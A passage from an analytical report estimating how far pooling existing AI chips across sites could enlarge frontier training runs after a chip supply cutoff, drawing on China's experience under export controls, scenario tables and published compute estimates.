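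The total may since have grown considerably. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If that figure refers to IT power, it corresponds to between 1.2 million H100e (if all the chips were H100s) and 1.8 million (if all were Blackwells).

Smuggled chips are harder to link to particular models. A White House official said in July 2026 that the Chinese developer Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips to build its Kimi K3 model, but Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan (2026), in *White House*).

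Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and it expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If every release took the same amount of computing, doubling the gap would mean losing about half of the company's capacity, a much larger share than the 22% of China's total that the Institute for Progress attributes to overseas clouds. The longer gap is only a forecast, however, and Moonshot's releases also depend on research and on access to rival models.

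The November rule may increase the computing available to everyone else. Data centers in Asia have started looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting a B300 fell 7% in less than a month, to $7.19 an hour, or about $2.90 per H100e-hour.

### Joining sites and training on Chinese chips

Pooling of the kind that would matter most in a full cutoff appears mainly in announcements.

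| Project | Announced scale | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Future Network Test Facility, a state research network | 40 cities and 55,000 km of fibre, with 98% of the efficiency of a single data center | Announcement without a documented frontier run |
| Meituan, a delivery and internet company | A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 50,000 Chinese accelerators | The company's claim |
| Z.ai, an AI developer | A 1-gigawatt site with only Chinese chips, and several clusters of more than 10,000 chips | One unnamed source, who says only part of the large site is running |

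The state network began operating in December 2025, according to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*. A 2% loss of efficiency is plausible, since Nvidia lost just under 4% in its own test over 1,000 kilometres. But efficiency depends on model size, batch size and the number of chips. Without those details, it is hard to tell from the 98% figure whether the network could support a frontier run.

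Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether Meituan's claim is technically plausible. If the claim is true, Chinese chips can work together in very large numbers. But 50,000 Ascend 910Cs would equal only 38,000 H100 equivalents, or 3% of Colossus 2.

Z.ai's site could be much larger. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* says the company's recent training history points to Huawei as the supplier. At Horinger's power use per chip, a full gigawatt would power roughly 480,000 to 630,000 Ascend 910Cs, depending on whether the gigawatt includes cooling. That is more than half of all 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026, so the site is probably far from full unless it uses newer chips.

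The best-documented Chinese experiment in mixing chips is still the one with 1,024 Ascend 910Bs, and low-communication training remains unproven near frontier scale.

The government has also tried to make better use of the country's data centers through its "East Data, West Compute" programme, which aims to move data processing inland. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) counts 633 large data centers and 60 AI computing centers in China in 2023. A newer five-year plan would put about $295 billion into a national network of AI data centers with at least 80% Chinese hardware, according to Enki AI's *China AI Data Center Expansion*.

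Empty data centers do not necessarily contain idle AI chips. Everlyn and colleagues report that China's data centers have high vacancy but too little AI capacity, because companies built much of the older space for many small customers. Connecting those buildings would provide space and power, which China already has. Developers in China can get a 100-megawatt data center in less than a year.

### Whether pooling kept training runs growing

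There is little evidence that restricting chip supply led Chinese developers to pool their existing chips into larger clusters. They kept improving their models, but the documented sources of additional computing were new chips and rental abroad. China's AI computing capacity was 2,185 exaFLOPS (billions of billions of operations per second) in June 2026, 2.77 times the level a year earlier, according to official figures reported in ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026). World capacity grew slightly more slowly, by a factor of 2.6.

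More efficient training probably helped Chinese developers at least as much as extra chips did. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Training took about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token. That is a fifteenth of Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini Ultra a year earlier. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic and wrote software to work around the slow connections between H800s.

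Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that the 2022 controls pushed Chinese laboratories towards efficient designs and openly released models. Open models save computing because other developers can build on them instead of repeating the pretraining, which in effect lets companies share the result of a training run without sharing their chips.

Chinese developers have also learned from American models through distillation, training one model on the answers of a more capable one. The Institute for Progress calls this a key reason why the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing for training. If computing for training grows fivefold a year, a 16-fold difference would take about 21 months to close. The comparison is rough, because a country's total capacity is not the same as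 the size of its largest training run, but it suggests that something other than hardware is closing much of the gap.

Distillation is becoming harder. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. The Business Times' sources say that American companies' safeguards against distillation contributed to a delay in its release, and that the new chip rule could push it into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) says Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

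China's experience is a poor guide to a complete cutoff because its developers kept receiving chips, though too few. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce only about a twenty-fifth as much computing capacity as Nvidia, but that output still adds to China's stock every month. Developers also had years of warning to stockpile chips.

Chinese companies could also rent the latest chips abroad and learn from models trained on clusters much larger than their own. In a global cutoff, nobody could rent newer chips abroad, and the leading developers would have no stronger model to distil, so they would have much more reason to take on the expense and difficulty of joining sites.

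The absence of large pooled runs in China may mean only that developers there had easier options. It suggests that companies will try almost everything else before pooling, but it does not show that pooling would fail. The rule on remote access could provide a better test of pooling after 17 February 2027, if it ends these developers' access to chips overseas and the United States also reduces smuggling.

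## How much larger a run the pooled stock could support

If a leading developer diverted chips from its own experiments, it could probably train a model with about four times the computation of the largest run reported so far. A developer that also rented chips widely might reach ten times, and an American national project about 16 times. Frontier runs have grown about fivefold a year, so these increases would equal 11 to 21 months of growth at that rate.

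### Combining the limits

The limits on pooling multiply together:

**usable chips = installed stock × share one actor controls × share released for the run × efficiency with mixed hardware × efficiency across the network**

**gain = usable chips ÷ chips in today's largest run**

Both chip counts are in H100e, and both runs last the same amount of time. Today's largest run already loses some time to failures and communication, so the two efficiencies cover only the extra losses from pooling.

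Growth compounds, so the time a gain lasts depends on its logarithm:

**years of past growth sustained = ln(gain) ÷ ln(annual growth)**

At fivefold growth, a tenfold gain lasts 2.30 ÷ 1.61 ≈ 1.4 years. Each further doubling of the gain adds only about five months.

### The largest run today

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took more computation to train than Grok 4, whose 5×10²⁶ FLOP is the highest figure on Epoch AI's public list. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites New York Times figures of 18 quintillion operations for training GPT-1 in 2018 and nearly an octillion (10²⁷) for GPT-6 Astra. Parekh calls this a 50-million-fold increase, which implies 9×10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra.

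Developers usually keep these totals secret, so larger runs may have gone unreported. Anthropic's runs are mostly much smaller. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that "most" allows exceptions. Nesov guesses 3×10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0, and 1.5×10²⁷ for the model whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed to January 2027.

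The number of chips behind GPT-6 Astra is less certain than the FLOP. If the run lasted 100 days, it needed about 170,000 H100e at 30% of the chips' 8-bit peak, or about 500,000 at the 21% of 16-bit peak that Reflection reached with Beam. A run with a lot of reinforcement learning could have needed even more. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% utilisation for reinforcement learning, compared with 15–35% for pretraining. The cases below use 300,000 H100e, which corresponds to 35% of the 16-bit peak.

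Developers could already train larger models without pooling chips across sites. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could complete about 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took. Those runs would total about 1.4×10²⁷ FLOP, about 1.5 times the training compute of GPT-6 Astra, and the site had this capacity a year ago.

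### Three cases

The table gives a central value for each input, with a range in brackets. The low end of each result combines the worst values for all the inputs and the high end combines the best, so results near the middle are more likely.

| | Own fleet | Renting widely | US national project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips controlled (million H100e) | 5 (3–6) | 9 (6–12) | 25 |
| Share of the world's running stock | 14% | 26% | 72% |
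| Share released for the run | 30% (15–50%) | 50% (30–60%) | 33% (15–60%) |
| Efficiency with mixed hardware | 95% (89–99%) | 90% (85–95%) | 85% (70–95%) |
| Efficiency across the network | 90% (80–96%) | 75% (60–90%) | 70% (50–90%) |
| Usable chips (million H100e) | 1.3 (0.3–2.9) | 3.0 (0.9–6.2) | 4.9 (1.3–12.8) |
| Gain over today's largest run | 4 (1–10) | 10 (3–21) | 16 (4–43) |
| Size of run (FLOP) | 4×10²⁷ | 9×10²⁷ | 1.5×10²⁸ |
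| Years of fivefold growth | 0.9 (0–1.4) | 1.4 (0.7–1.9) | 1.7 (0.9–2.3) |

**A developer using its own fleet.** Power forecasts imply that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have nearly 6 million H100e by the end of 2026, but their spending points to fewer. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. At the $2.07 per H100e-hour that it paid in 2025, this would buy an average of 2.8 million H100e over the year. To average that, a fleet that started the year at 1.74 million would have to reach about 4 million by December. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. The table uses 5 million, which is between the power and spending estimates for OpenAI.

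Research and development takes about half of such a fleet. A run using 30% of the fleet would therefore take three-fifths of the research chips, without taking any from users. It would need 1.5 million H100e before losses, more than Colossus 2 holds, so the developer would probably have to link two sites. The 90% network efficiency comes from the estimate for large-batch training across Microsoft's two Fairwater sites.

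**A developer renting widely.** Suppose the same developer rents another 4 million H100e and uses three-quarters of them for the run. With the 1.5 million from its own fleet, the run would use 4.5 million, about as many as the five largest known sites hold together. At $2.70 an hour, renting the 4 million for 100 days would cost $26 billion, half of OpenAI's computing budget for 2026. The real price would be higher, because the developer would be bidding for more than a tenth of the world's running stock. The chips would also be spread over more sites and more types, so both efficiencies would be lower.

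**A national project.** In the third column, one run gets a third of the 25 million H100e running in the United States. Inference, which serves users, takes roughly two-thirds of AI computing, so the government could free that third without cutting inference only by stopping every other training run and experiment in the country. Freeing 60% of the chips would also require cutting inference by about 40%.

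The efficiencies are mostly guesses at this scale, especially for a mix of Nvidia chips, TPUs and Trainium chips. The low figure for network efficiency, 50%, is close to the loss that Epoch AI's 2025 evidence on low-communication training suggests for 23 sites, but losses were much smaller in newer experiments on small models.

### Which input matters most

For the national project, the share of chips released from other work makes the biggest difference:

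| Input | Range | Highest gain ÷ lowest gain | Effect on growth sustained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share released for the run | 15–60% | 4.0 | 10 months |
| Chips in today's largest run | 170,000–500,000 | 2.9 | 8 months |
| Installed stock | 25–50 million H100e | 2.0 | 5 months |
| Efficiency across the network | 50–90% | 1.8 | 4 months |
| Efficiency with mixed hardware | 70–95% | 1.4 | 2 months |

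Apart from the uncertainty about today's largest run, the released share is also the most important factor for a developer using its own fleet. For a developer that rents chips, the number available to rent matters just as much. Technical problems with pooling therefore affect the result less than decisions about who gives up chips and for how long. Installing the chips already sold but not yet running would add two to three months.

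Changing the assumed growth rate has a modest effect. A 16-fold gain lasts 2.0 years at fourfold growth and 1.6 years at sixfold.

The starting point matters more. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, would have brought the largest run to about 5×10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. GPT-6 Astra used less than a fifth of that. Epoch AI warned in May that it had limited data on closed models after early 2025, so unreported runs may have kept up with the trend. Grok 4 may also have been unusually large for its time.

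If the reported figures are right, though, the largest runs have recently grown only about 1.6-fold a year. A developer pooling its own fleet would then fall just short of the old trend, while one renting widely would get about four months ahead of it and the national project about eight. At the recent growth rate, even the fourfold gain would cover three years of growth.

### Published estimates and new chips

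The largest published estimates depend on chips companies had not yet bought. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, calculated that an American national project could complete a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. They valued the relevant hardware in the country at $99 billion and assumed that buyers would add about $230 billion a year for three years, so existing chips made up about an eighth of the total by cost.

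Deliveries since then have brought the number of H100e running in the United States to about 25 million, close to the 27 million Berg and Ho expected the project to have. But they assumed that a single run would use every chip at 40% utilisation, with no loss from mixing hardware or linking sites. Those assumptions explain nearly all of the 13-fold difference between their figure and this report's central estimate for a national project.

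Their estimate that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts is also too low for today's chips, partly because they reduced each chip's power in line with its utilisation. At Colossus 2's 0.85 kW per H100e, 27 million H100e would need 23 gigawatts of IT power, more than twenty times as much as any known site has.

Berg and Ho estimated that bringing American computing under one organisation, without any new chips, would make the largest run four to five times as large and move growth forward by about a year. That fits the figures here, in which the country has five times as many chips as one leading developer.

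In 2024 Epoch AI examined what could limit training runs by 2030 and also arrived at 2×10²⁹ FLOP. It assumed that chip production would grow by 30–100% a year, so its supply totals do not apply after a cutoff. But its assumptions about how the chips would be divided are still useful. It expected one developer to hold 10–40% of the stock and to use about 80% of that share for training.

The 80% figure also depends on growth. If a developer spends as much computing on training each model as on running it, and training grows fourfold a year, it uses four units to train its next model for every unit it uses to run the present one. If training stops growing, the same reasoning gives an even split. Half of 10–40% of today's stock is 1.8 to 7 million H100e. Before any efficiency losses, that is 6 to 23 times as many as today's largest run uses, which is close to the range for a developer that rents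 widely.

Epoch AI also calculated two limits on training runs that do not depend on chip production. The limit set by the supply of training data is at least 6×10²⁸ FLOP, and the limit set by unavoidable delays in the calculations is at least 3×10³⁰ FLOP. Even the most optimistic case in the table, at about 4×10²⁸ FLOP, is below both.

Epoch AI's 2026 study of who uses the world's chips shows how much room is left for larger runs, though it does not estimate the largest possible one. A developer with 14% of the stock that somehow acquired all the rest would have only seven times as many chips, enough for its runs to grow fivefold a year for 1.2 years. The study's projections of the leaders' rising shares do not apply once supply is cut off, because they assume that the stock keeps growing threefold a year.

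Two forum posts directly consider a war over Taiwan. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* supposes that the US government gives rivals' computing power to OpenBrain, the leading American company in the *AI 2027* scenario. This gives OpenBrain a one-time 2.5-fold increase in computing power, equal to seven months of growth at fivefold a year. New supply then falls by a factor of 12 to 18, but the US and China keep making some chips at home, so the post's later totals assume reduced supply rather than a complete cutoff. The totals also cover all of a company's computing, not a single training run.

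*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* gives no run size, but argues that America's larger existing stock might be an advantage if the war destroyed chip factories on both sides. It cites one estimate that other companies would take 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that the world's microprocessor production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. Pooling could cover most of a 20-month gap if a developer rented widely or a government took control, but it would make almost no difference to a 15-year gap.

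### Why the gain comes only once

Pooling makes a larger training run possible, but it can't keep increasing the maximum size. Once a developer has gathered the chips, it can train another model of the same size every 100 days. It needs more chips to train a larger one, and the supply soon runs out.

The developer that rents widely uses 4.5 million H100e, before losses, in its first pooled run. A run five times as large a year later would need 22.5 million at the same efficiency, nearly two-thirds of the world's running stock. Another fivefold increase the year after that would need 112 million, about three times as many as exist.

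New supply has no such limit. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a developer that kept its share of the stock would match the national project's 16-fold gain in 2.3 years and then keep growing.

### Longer runs and better methods

Longer runs would give a developer a one-time gain of only about two months over the old trend. Extending a run from 100 days to nine months increases its compute by as much as seven months of growth at fivefold a year, but the model arrives nearly six months later. The chips are also unavailable for other work during those extra months.

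Better training methods can keep improving models even if the stock of chips is fixed. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to improved algorithms. According to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), these let a model reach a higher level with the same computation or less. Nesov guesses that methods that became available in 2026 are equivalent to about a threefold increase in computation. A model as good as Fable 5.0 would then take about 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 3×10²⁶. If methods improved that much every year, after three years they would be equivalent to a 27-fold increase in computation, which is more than the national project's pooled chips would provide.

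However, some methods work better in larger runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a model design that divides the work among specialised groups of parameters might improve efficiency only 1.1-fold in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but fourfold in one of 10²⁵. If many methods behave this way, progress would slow once runs stopped growing, and a pooled run would bring more benefit than the extra compute alone.

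It is also hard to measure how much a larger run improves a model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a chart of Anthropic's pretraining loss, the error a model makes in predicting text. Researchers can use this loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it leaves out what the model learns in reinforcement learning.

### One larger run or more experiments

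Developers might not want a larger run even if they could gather the chips, and their recent choices support this. At the efficiency assumed for GPT-6 Astra, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs only about 33,000 H100e for 100 days. Anthropic has millions of H100e, so it could have trained much larger models than most of those it released in 2026.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two reasons why companies avoided giant training runs. Such a run would tie up their chips for months, and most companies would have to split it across several sites, which is less efficient. Further training of existing models also offered comparable improvements for a tiny fraction of the cost.

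A simple model shows what a large run would cost in lost research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

**speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45**

In the own-fleet case, the developer has 2.5 million H100e for research. If its final run grows from 300,000 to 1.5 million, the number left for experiments falls from 2.2 million to 1 million. With the same staff, progress slows to:

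(1.0 ÷ 2.2)^0.45 ≈ 0.70

Over 100 days, the developer loses about 30 days of progress. If methods improve threefold a year, those 30 days are equivalent to about 9% more computation, far less than the fourfold gain from the larger run.

If the developer keeps the chips on large runs permanently, its methods would improve about 2.2-fold a year instead of threefold. After roughly four and a half years, the lost progress would cancel the gain from larger runs.

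The exponents are uncertain, and the formula leaves out the risk that a run fails. Berg and Ho note that companies test big increases in scale in stages, and that GPT-4.5 took more time and work than expected. A developer is therefore more likely to pool its chips for an occasional large run, once experiments have found a method worth using at that scale, than to use most of them for training all the time.
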